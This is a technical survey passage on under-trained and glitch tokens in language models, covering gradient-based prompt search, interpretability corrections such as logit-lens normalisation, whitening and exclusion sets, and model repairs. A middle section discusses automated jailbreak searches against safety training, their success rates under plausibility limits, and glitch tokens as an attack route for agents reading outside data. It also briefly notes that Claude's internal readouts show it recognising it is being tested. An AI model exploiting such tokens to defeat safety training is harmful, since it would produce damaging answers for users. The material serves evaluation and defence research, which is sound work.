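Some search methods snap the vector after every step and continue from the snapped position. A search that lands on a central row in GPT-J may then stay there. If the next step has a cosine of 0.1 with the best ordinary token, the vector will snap back to a central row unless the step is at least five times as long as the distance from the mean to that token. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, warn that such methods can stagnate when the nearest tokens are far away. Their method, PEZ, computes the gradient at the snapped tokens but applies it to a separate, unsnapped copy, so small steps add up until the vector reaches another token. *Prompt Recovery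 for Image Generation Models* (2024) also keeps the best prompt from the whole run, so a bad final snap doesn't replace a better earlier prompt.

Wen and colleagues used PEZ to find short captions that make an image generator reproduce a given picture. The captions mixed relevant words, such as "milkyway" and "campfire" for a night scene, with gibberish. When the researchers removed most of the vocabulary, leaving only tokens from a list of artists' names and common image-prompt phrases, the similarity between the original and generated pictures rose by 0.005 to 0.029 on all four datasets. Typical scores were 0.6 to 0.7. The gain may have nothing to do with under-trained tokens, because the list also limited the search to words that suit image prompts.

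*Prompt Waywardness* (2021) instead defines the nearest row as the one with the highest inner product with $x$. Unlike Euclidean distance, the inner product doesn't penalise long rows, so it favours them and disadvantages central ones. A row inside the cloud of other rows can never have the highest score, because its score is a weighted average of theirs.

*Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random directions* tested this on GPT-J's embeddings by recording which token had the highest inner product with each of 3 million random vectors. Only 510 tokens never came first, and they included 85 of the 133 "truly weird" tokens. With random embeddings, every token came first at least 16 times. The post offers this as a partial explanation for why GPT models can't say these tokens, but GPT-J computes its output with a separate matrix. The result is more relevant to prompt search,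 because snapping by inner product would rarely, if ever, return those 85 tokens. Many single letters and digits also never came first, so a token's absence from the results doesn't show that it is under-trained.

### Ranking swaps by a linear estimate

Another kind of search always works with real tokens and changes one at a time. Suppose the goal is to make a model say "tulip", and let $f$ be the log probability of that word. Trying every token at every position would take far too many runs of the model. The search instead computes the gradient $g$ of $f$ at the current token's embedding $e_c$ and estimates the effect of each swap:

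$$f(e_i) - f(e_c) \approx (e_i - e_c)\cdot g.$$

It then runs the model on some of the most promising swaps and keeps the best. Since $e_c \cdot g$ is the same for every candidate, the ranking depends only on

$$e_i \cdot g = \lVert e_i \rVert\,\lVert g \rVert \cos(e_i, g).$$

Embedding rows with large norms tend to land at the top or bottom of this ranking. Rows near the center get about the average score, so this method rarely picks them, whereas nearest-token snapping tends to.

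The estimate leaves out curvature, so its main error is $\tfrac{1}{2}(e_i - e_c)^{\top} H (e_i - e_c)$, where $H$ contains the second derivatives of $f$. In a given direction, this error grows with the square of the distance. Suppose the current row has length 1, and two candidates at right angles to it have the same cosine with $g$ but lengths 1 and 3. The longer candidate scores three times as high, but its squared distance from the current row is 10 instead of 2, so with similar curvature its error is five times as large. The first layer also normalizes its input, so the longer candidate can't have three times the effect.

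The estimate is even less useful if the current token's row is near zero. The gradient then describes how the first layer responds to vectors too short for normalization to scale to full length, but most ordinary rows are longer than that.

In a tied model, unused tokens can also enter the shortlist together, because the common direction $v$ gives them all nearly the same score. Land and Bartolo confirmed thousands of under-trained tokens in Gemma 2B, more than enough to fill a shortlist of a few hundred. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

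*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) measured how good the estimate was while searching for text that activates particular SAE features in Gemma 2 2B. For 50 features, it tested swaps from the 1,024 best-ranked tokens. Swaps near the top of the ranking improved the prompt barely more often than those near the bottom, but they produced a disproportionate share of the total gain. The estimate is noisy, but it does find some unusually good swaps.

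Cardoso and colleagues also tested swaps that the model itself considered likely in context. Many of the swaps that helped inserted tokens that the estimate had ranked near the bottom, mostly punctuation and formatting. These tokens may share a difference from the average row, which could explain the low ranks because the gradient would raise or lower the whole group's scores together. Short rows alone wouldn't explain them if scores were centred on zero, since a short row would land near the middle. But the team didn't report row lengths or directions, and a sample of likely tokens contains few rare ones.

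Wu and colleagues attribute the estimate's errors to distance, so their search for glitch tokens considers only near neighbours. When they widened the neighbourhood, they found fewer glitch tokens in most models. This is consistent with an error that grows with the square of the distance, but glitch tokens also tend to cluster, so a narrow search may find more of them just by staying within a cluster.

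A prompt can look strange without being an artefact of poorly trained embeddings. In the study by Cardoso and colleagues, three people rated how clearly prompts showed what a feature responds to. For the plain gradient search, which often produces gibberish, prompts that activated the feature more strongly got better ratings (correlation 0.645). Penalizing unlikely text didn't noticeably improve the ratings.

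### What a successful jailbreak measures

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model fulfil a request its safety training should have taught it to refuse. Evaluators search for jailbreaks automatically and report the share of requests for which the jailbreaks work. Such searches can turn up under-trained tokens. Land and Bartolo note that several of the under-trained tokens they found in Llama 2 had already appeared in earlier work on steering model outputs with prompts.

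According to vauban's *Tokenizer Embedding Analysis*, developer notes on two small Qwen models, tokens with poorly trained embeddings waste search steps. The notes also say that refusals disappear because the output collapses into noise, not because the prompt evades safety training. A test that counts every answer without a refusal as a success would count this noise too.

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, labelled 2,000 responses by hand under a stricter standard, counting a response as a success only if it was both harmful and relevant to the request. The automatic judge they used for their main results agreed with the human labels 92% of the time and wrongly counted 4% of the failures as successes.

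Even a coherent harmful answer may depend on a tokenizer fault. Replacing the suspicious token with shorter tokens that spell the same text, as GlitchPatch does, can test this. If the model now refuses, the prompt's success depended on how the text was split. But any change to an optimized prompt's tokens could break it, so a control should split an ordinary token in the same prompt.

Testing a prompt on other models can also help show whether it relies on an under-trained token, because a different tokenizer usually splits the same text differently. Land and Bartolo picked likely under-trained strings from Claude 2's tokenizer and confirmed some as problematic in Claude 2.1. None worked on the Claude 3 models, which appear to use a different tokenizer. A jailbreak that relies on such a token should also fail on a model with a different tokenizer. But failure to transfer is weak evidence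 on its own, because models also differ in their safety training.

The best evidence on how much jailbreaks depend on odd text comes from Boreiko and colleagues, although they didn't study under-trained tokens as such. They counted pairs of neighbouring tokens in a trillion tokens of text and used the counts to score how plausible a prompt is. They then adapted five search methods to a limit that 99.9% of ordinary text passes. The table gives the success rates of the strongest method on 300 harmful requests:

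| Model | No limit | Prompt must be plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 82% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 96% |
| Average of ten models | 89% | 82% |

Without the limit, successful prompts for Llama 2 7B relied heavily on token pairs that never occurred in the corpus. For Llama 3.1 8B, the pairs were more natural even without the limit. Most of the successes therefore seem to reflect real weaknesses in safety training. The prompts also kept transferring to most of the other models tested, no matter how strict the limit was. But the comparison can't show exactly what share of the successes depends on under-trained tokens, because two common tokens can form a rare pair, and the score is an average over eight tokens, so an occasional rare token may still pass.

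Chance also affects the result of a search. When Cardoso and colleagues repeated a gradient search from the same starting prompt, the final activations typically differed by a fifth of the highest activation in a large text collection. If jailbreak searches vary as much, we could learn little about the effect of under-trained tokens by comparing a single run with them to a single run without them.

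### When leaving the tokens out hides a risk

The easy remedy is to exclude under-trained tokens from the search. This is reasonable for measuring how well safety training works on text made of well-trained tokens. But it underestimates the risk in use, because a harmful answer does the same damage whether it results from weak safety training or a poorly trained embedding.

Such tokens also occur in real inputs. In an example from Tang and colleagues, one model described "fortawesome", part of the name of an icon library, as a game about building forts. With a space after "fort", the model described the library correctly. In natural texts that contain glitch tokens, splitting those tokens into shorter ones lowered the model's loss per byte by 8.4% on average. Many of those glitch tokens are well trained, so the figure doesn't apply to under-trained tokens alone. Land and Bartolo point out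 that the risk grows when models act as agents and process outside data, which may contain such tokens by accident or on purpose.

Excluding unreachable tokens is easier to justify, at least if users can enter only text. But checking each token separately isn't enough, because neighbouring characters can change how the tokenizer splits the text. For example, GPT-4's tokenizer has the token "$PostalCodesNL", which it may not produce if a space comes first. Evaluators should therefore decode the whole prompt, encode it again and test the result. If the model's weights are public, anyone who runs it can enter token IDs directly, so even unreachable tokens are possible inputs.

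A plausibility limit can also exclude ordinary prompts from an evaluation. When Boreiko and colleagues translated their test requests, the filter rejected 69% of the Finnish versions, 60% of the Hungarian and 29% of the German, but only 0.3% of the English originals. Reporting success rates with and without the excluded tokens, over several runs, would show how much the exclusion changes the result.

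## Correcting for bad token vectors

Training methods such as Coupled Adam can prevent some of the distortion in token vectors, but anyone who studies a finished model has to correct for it. Most corrections change only the vectors or the token list a tool uses, while repairs change the model or its input. Each correction fixes some faults, and several make other faults worse.

### Dividing by length

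If we divide each logit-lens score by the length of the token's row, the tokens are ranked by $\cos(u_i, h)$ alone. In the earlier three-token example, this moves the token with the long row (cosine 0.6) from first place to last, below the ordinary token (0.8). But it puts the token with the short row (0.9) first, even though that row's direction may be mostly noise.

In a real model, noise rarely matches a state that well. Among 1,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the best typically has a cosine of only about 0.05 with a given state, so a token with a cosine of 0.2 stays well ahead. Random rows mainly cause trouble in lists where nothing matches well, including those of many features. Rows along the common direction $v$, however, can all have a large cosine with the same vector, and dividing by length doesn't change that.

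Whether dividing by row length helps depends on the model. Many improbable tokens in GPT-2 have long rows, so division lowers their scores. The reserved slots in GPT-OSS have very short output rows, so division would raise their scores. The first step should therefore be to plot the matrix's row lengths and mark the tokens known to be unused.

If some rows are unusually long and others unusually short, a floor on the divisor is safer. Dividing by $\max(\lVert u_i \rVert, c)$, where $c$ is the median length, shortens long rows without lengthening short ones. With $c = 1$, the three tokens score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.09. A near-zero row can still come first when all other scores are negative, so this version also needs a check for such rows. With both versions, the list at the last layer no longer matches the model's own prediction, because that prediction depends on the row lengths.

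### Which average to subtract

Subtracting the mean row doesn't change a plain logit-lens list, because it shifts every row equally. It matters only if we also rescale the rows or compare them by cosine, and the result then depends on how we compute the mean.

An ordinary mean gives every vocabulary entry the same weight, and most entries are rare. Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024), in *Zipfian Whitening*, illustrate this with two samples of words. Drawing evenly from a vocabulary gives words like "scintillation", "rubato" and "skookum", while drawing from running text gives "the", "for" and "station". They propose weighting each vector by $p_i$, the word's share of the text. Applied to the rows of $U$, this gives

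$$m = \sum_i p_i u_i, \qquad C = \sum_i p_i (u_i - m)(u_i - m)^{\top}, \qquad \tilde u_i = C^{-1/2}(u_i - m).$$

Subtracting $m$ is centring. Multiplying by $C^{-1/2}$ is whitening, which stretches the vectors along directions where they vary little and shrinks them along directions where they vary a lot, so that their spread is equal in all directions. The name "Zipfian" refers to Zipf's law, which describes how steeply word frequencies fall from the most common word to the rarest.

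Yokoi and colleagues tested both kinds of average on GloVe and Word2Vec, two older sets of word vectors. The scores measure how well sentence vectors built from these words agree with human ratings of sentence similarity:

| | GloVe | Word2Vec |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 46.17 | 56.98 |
| Centred, every word weighted equally | 45.17 | 55.85 |
| Centred, weighted by frequency | 52.25 | 58.84 |
| Whitened, every word weighted equally | 52.21 | 56.03 |
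| Whitened, weighted by frequency | 66.92 | 66.50 |

Ordinary centring made both sets slightly worse, and weighting by frequency made them clearly better. The weighting also matters for measuring how crowded a set of vectors is. Across different versions of the vectors, the usual measure, average cosine, had almost no correlation with the similarity scores, while a frequency-weighted measure of evenness had a correlation above 0.8.

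Weighted whitening also gives GloVe's more informative words longer vectors, which whitening with equal weights does not do. Dividing each vector by its length afterwards would discard this information.

Hidden states from running text need no extra weighting, because common words already appear there more often. When Yokoi and colleagues undid this natural weighting before whitening BERT's states, the score fell from 64.91 to 60.53.

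Frequency weighting keeps tokens that never occur from distorting $m$ or $C$, because they have $p_i = 0$, but it can also make their bad rows stand out more after whitening. Suppose 2% of the vocabulary is unused and has rows equal to $2v$, where $v$ is a unit vector, while all other rows average zero along $v$ with a standard deviation of 0.1. Whitening with equal weights leaves the unused rows 6.6 standard deviations from the mean, because they add to the measured spread, whereas frequency weights leave them 20 standard deviations away. The larger distance helps in finding unused tokens but harms a readout that still includes them, so frequency-weighted whitening works best with an exclusion set. Nobody seems to have tested the combination on a logit lens.

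### Removing directions

Another approach is to delete the directions that seem to cause the trouble. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) does this with EmbedFilter, a method for improving text embeddings. A text embedding is a single vector for a whole text, used for example to search for similar documents. When Wu and colleagues applied the logit lens to such vectors from language models, the top tokens were mostly common ones such as " the" and commas.

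EmbedFilter computes the singular value decomposition of $U$ and keeps only the directions $q_k$ with medium singular values. To find out which directions promote common tokens, the researchers estimated a hidden state that would make the model predict every token at its average frequency. They then removed one direction at a time and measured how much the logits of the 100 most frequent tokens changed. These logits changed most when the researchers removed directions with the largest or smallest singular values. Removing the same directions affected the logits of rare tokens much less.

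The filter improved the average score on MTEB, a broad benchmark for text embeddings, by up to 14.1%. A test on Qwen2.5-0.5B compared different ways of removing half the dimensions:

| Directions removed | Average MTEB score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.07 |
| Largest and smallest singular values | 54.57 |
| Smallest only | 53.19 |
| Largest only | 47.53 |
| Medium only | 47.13 |

Most of the gain seems to come from removing directions with small singular values. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) found these directions to be unusually important. In ten models, Xu replaced the final hidden state's component along the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values by that component's average over other texts. The logits moved less than after random changes of the same length, as expected, but the predicted probabilities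 and the loss changed several times as much. The model's top token changed in 25% to 48% of texts, compared with 10% to 29% for the random changes.

A small singular value means that the vocabulary *as a whole* varies little along a direction, but the few tokens that are plausible in a given context may still differ along it. Xu's example is "She poured the milk into the", where "cup" and "glass" are both likely. If a change moves token $t$'s logit by $\delta_t$, its overall size and its approximate effect on the prediction are

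$$D = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{s<t} (\delta_s - \delta_t)^2, \qquad F = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{s<t} p_s\, p_t\, (\delta_s - \delta_t)^2,$$

where $n$ is the size of the vocabulary. $D$ counts every pair of tokens equally, while $F$ weights each pair by the two tokens' probabilities. Raising "cup" a little and lowering "glass" by the same amount barely affects $D$ but can reverse the prediction.

The two findings are compatible. Xu found that pairs of frequent tokens differ along the smallest directions far more than random pairs do, which agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding that these directions affect frequent tokens. Next-token prediction requires the model to choose between words such as "a" and "the", which document search doesn't need. EmbedFilter is therefore a reasonable correction when studying what a text is about, but a bad one when studying why the model chose one word over another.

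It also isn't designed to remove odd tokens. For a passage about the logit lens, the filtered list for Llama 3.1 8B contains " activations" and " representations", but also "ambre" and "sole", which have no obvious connection to the passage.

EmbedFilter might still remove the common direction $v$ by accident. If 1,000 unused rows equal $2v$, they add 4,000 to the squared singular value along $v$, whereas 100,000 rows of length 1 spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions contribute about 24 per direction. With enough unused rows, $v$ would be among the directions with the largest singular values, which EmbedFilter deletes.

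Removing $v$ alone would be more precise, but it makes sense only for differences and features, not for whole states. In the earlier example, a difference between two states gave every unused token a score of +1, and removing $v$ lowers that score to 0. On a whole state, the same tokens scored −10 because the model was suppressing them, so removing $v$ *raises* them to 0. That could put them at the top of any list where ordinary tokens score below zero.

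### Building an exclusion set

An exclusion set avoids these side effects because it leaves all other tokens unchanged. Land and Bartolo's method for finding under-trained tokens can be adapted to build one for interpretability.

1. Run the encode-decode check with the tokenizer version the study uses, and keep separate lists of unreachable tokens, control tokens and partial characters.
2. Rank the rest by an indicator from the matrix that the tool uses. For a logit lens this is the direction of the output row, compared with rows known to be unused. For prompt search in an untied model it is the length of the input row.
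3. Plot the indicator and look for a gap. Land and Bartolo found a separate peak near zero in most models, and a cutoff between the two peaks has a better justification than a fixed percentage.
4. Ask the model to repeat the candidates, using several different prompts, and exclude those that fail on all of them. A single prompt is not enough: the vauban notes cite a false-positive rate of about 70% for such tests.

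Recording why each token is in the set lets readers dispute the inclusion of some tokens, such as partial characters, without rejecting the whole list.

Vauban, a toolkit that includes prompt search, uses a much simpler rule. It computes the length of every embedding and drops tokens whose length is more than three standard deviations from the mean. This takes about a second and doesn't require running the model, but it can miss very short embeddings. Lengths can't be negative, so if the standard deviation is more than a third of the mean, even an embedding of length zero is kept. The rule can also drop good tokens. If all tokens were well trained and their lengths normally distributed, it would still drop about 410 of Qwen2.5's 151,936 tokens.

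The developers' measurements suggest that short rows are a weak sign of abnormal behaviour in these models. In the smaller of their two Qwen models, 0.3% of the 2,000 tokens with the shortest rows behaved abnormally, the same as in a random sample of 2,000. In the larger model, the rates were 0.3% for short rows and 0.6% for the random sample. Each percentage represents only six to twelve tokens, so a modest connection is still possible. Both models tie their weights, so we wouldn't expect unused rows to be especially short. The notes call length an imperfect proxy and recommend testing behaviour.

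Anthropic's researchers instead filtered the output of their template lens, removing irrelevant words that kept recurring. These words appeared even though the lens centres and whitens its vectors, so those steps don't guarantee clean lists. The filter worked, but *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls it "not a principled approach".

Filtering out recurring words can remove words that recur because they are relevant every time. In the same paper, "fake" and "fictional" appear in J-lens readouts when Claude recognizes that it is being tested. If all the transcripts in a study were tests, these words might appear in the readouts for most of them, and someone who didn't see the connection could filter out the main finding. It would be safer to count recurring words in readouts from unrelated, ordinary text and to finalize the list before reading the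 transcripts of interest.

### Rare tokens that mean something

Excluding tokens with bad vectors affects some languages more than others. *From Where Words Come* found that most under-trained tokens in CodeGemma and Qwen 2.5 Coder are non-Latin words or characters. The abnormal tokens in vauban's tests include the beginnings of Polish and Turkish words and pieces of Arabic and Cyrillic text.

Excluding a token that fails the behavioural test usually loses little, because the model hardly learned to use it. Land and Bartolo's confirmed tokens for Llama 3 70B include "ーション", the Japanese equivalent of the ending "-tion". The ending is very common, so the tokenizer probably absorbs it into longer tokens most of the time. Excluding this token doesn't remove Japanese words with that ending from a readout.

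Researchers lose more when they filter tokens with a broader rule. A filter that removes non-Latin text would have hidden the Chinese tokens for "what does this mean" that affect how Qwen3.6-27B processes puns. Removing every token that holds part of a character would mostly affect scripts whose characters take several bytes each. Researchers working in English may also lose tokens they need. In GPT-2, the tab and carriage-return characters look untrained, but someone studying how the model formats code may need them.

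Researchers can avoid most of this loss by marking suspicious tokens in the list instead of deleting them. Deletion is hard to avoid in automated steps, such as asking another model to summarize a readout. In those cases, researchers should report how many tokens they removed from each writing system.

### Resetting rows and repairing the model

Instead of excluding an untrained token, one can replace its row with the mean of the trained rows. On the output side, the token's logit then becomes the average logit of the trained tokens. An average can't exceed the highest value, so the token can't take first place from every trained token. Its probability is limited too. With $n$ trained tokens and logits $z_j$,

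$$\exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_j z_j\Big) \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \exp(z_j),$$

so a reset token gets at most $1/n$ of the trained tokens' total probability. If we reset 1,000 rows in a vocabulary with 100,000 trained tokens, they can take at most about 1% together, and far less when the model is confident. In a readout, resetting has almost the same effect as exclusion, because the tokens move to the middle of the list. Researchers can do this in a separate copy of $U$ that only the lens uses, which leaves the model unchanged.

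On the input side, resetting gives a near-zero embedding a normal length, but it also gives all reset tokens the same embedding, so the model can't tell them apart. Even embeddings that are only similar may be a problem. *To See the Unseen* (2026) compared 99 unused tokens in four Gemma 3 models with 100 random used ones and found that the unused tokens' embeddings were more alike, especially in the smaller models. In fine-tuning on logic problems, runs with ordinary words and letters as symbols reached about 90% accuracy within 500 steps, while runs with unseen tokens took about 5,000, possibly in part because their embeddings were so similar. Adding a little independent noise to each reset embedding would at least let the model distinguish the tokens, though it would still have to learn what they mean.

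GlitchCleaner, from Fan and colleagues, repairs the model's behaviour without replacing rows. It adds small trained branches to selected layers, increasing the number of parameters by less than 0.1%. A gate turns the branches on only for some inputs, so the model should behave normally on the rest. They report that it repaired 86.88% of glitch tokens on average with no loss of general ability. Tang and colleagues, whose tests also cover spelling and character counts, measured an average repair rate of 70.73% across ten models. They also found that repairs of this kind lowered general benchmark scores by 0.04 to 0.18 percentage points.

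A successful repair doesn't make the model's internals easier to interpret. GlitchCleaner's gated branches respond to glitch tokens in the input, but a logit lens can list odd tokens even on an ordinary prompt. The gate should stay closed on such a prompt, which leaves the hidden states, $U$ and the lens's list unchanged. When the gate opens, the researcher is studying the original model plus a trained correction. An attribution graph might trace a correct answer to the added branches, which doesn't explain how the original model processes the token.

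Repairing a token's vector changes the model's weights, and whether that is acceptable depends on the question. If a company deploys the repaired model, that is the right one to study. If the question is why the original model failed, the repair is useful only as an experiment, with the unrepaired model as the comparison. Splitting the token into shorter ones changes the input rather than the weights, but the same reasoning applies.

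### How to check a result

Researchers should plot the row lengths, build the exclusion set and decide on any other corrections before looking at any results. Otherwise they can easily keep adjusting the filter until the list looks meaningful.

Researchers should report the result both with and without the excluded tokens. If the conclusion changes, it depends on which tokens were excluded, and readers need to see the ones responsible. As a control, researchers can instead remove the same number of trained tokens, chosen at random but matched to the excluded tokens as closely as possible in frequency and script. If this changes the conclusion just as much, the result was fragile for reasons unrelated to under-training.

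The choice of control tokens can make a large difference. In Xu's study, the contrast between the model's two leading candidates lay at least nine times as much in the smallest singular directions as the contrast between two random vocabulary entries. Most of that gap came from frequency, because the ratio fell to between 1.3 and 1.6 when the comparison pairs were drawn according to how often the model predicts them. Random vocabulary entries are mostly rare, so an ordinary token will look special next to them. Similarly, a strange token in a readout is best judged by how often tokens of similar frequency appear in readouts of unrelated prompts.

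The last step is to test whether the model uses the token's direction. One experiment in Anthropic's J-lens paper has a good control for this. The prompts implied a concept without naming it, such as France through croissants and the Louvre, and asked for a country that the sentence did *not* describe. Removing the J-lens vector for the implied concept in the earlier layers tested made the model give the forbidden answer about five times as often. A change of the same size along the vector for another concept in the same category had a much smaller effect.

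For a suspected under-trained token, the comparison should also include the common direction $v$. Researchers could change the state by the same amount along the token's vector, the vectors of other unused tokens, and $v$ alone (mapped to the right layer if they use a J-lens). If all of these affect the output equally, the model may be using the shared direction, but the text of that token means nothing. Researchers should measure the effect as a change in the output probabilities, since Xu found that small changes in the logits can reverse a prediction, and they should report it for each prompt. In Xu's experiments, the extra loss compared with random changes was close to zero for the typical text, and a tenth of the texts accounted for most of the total.
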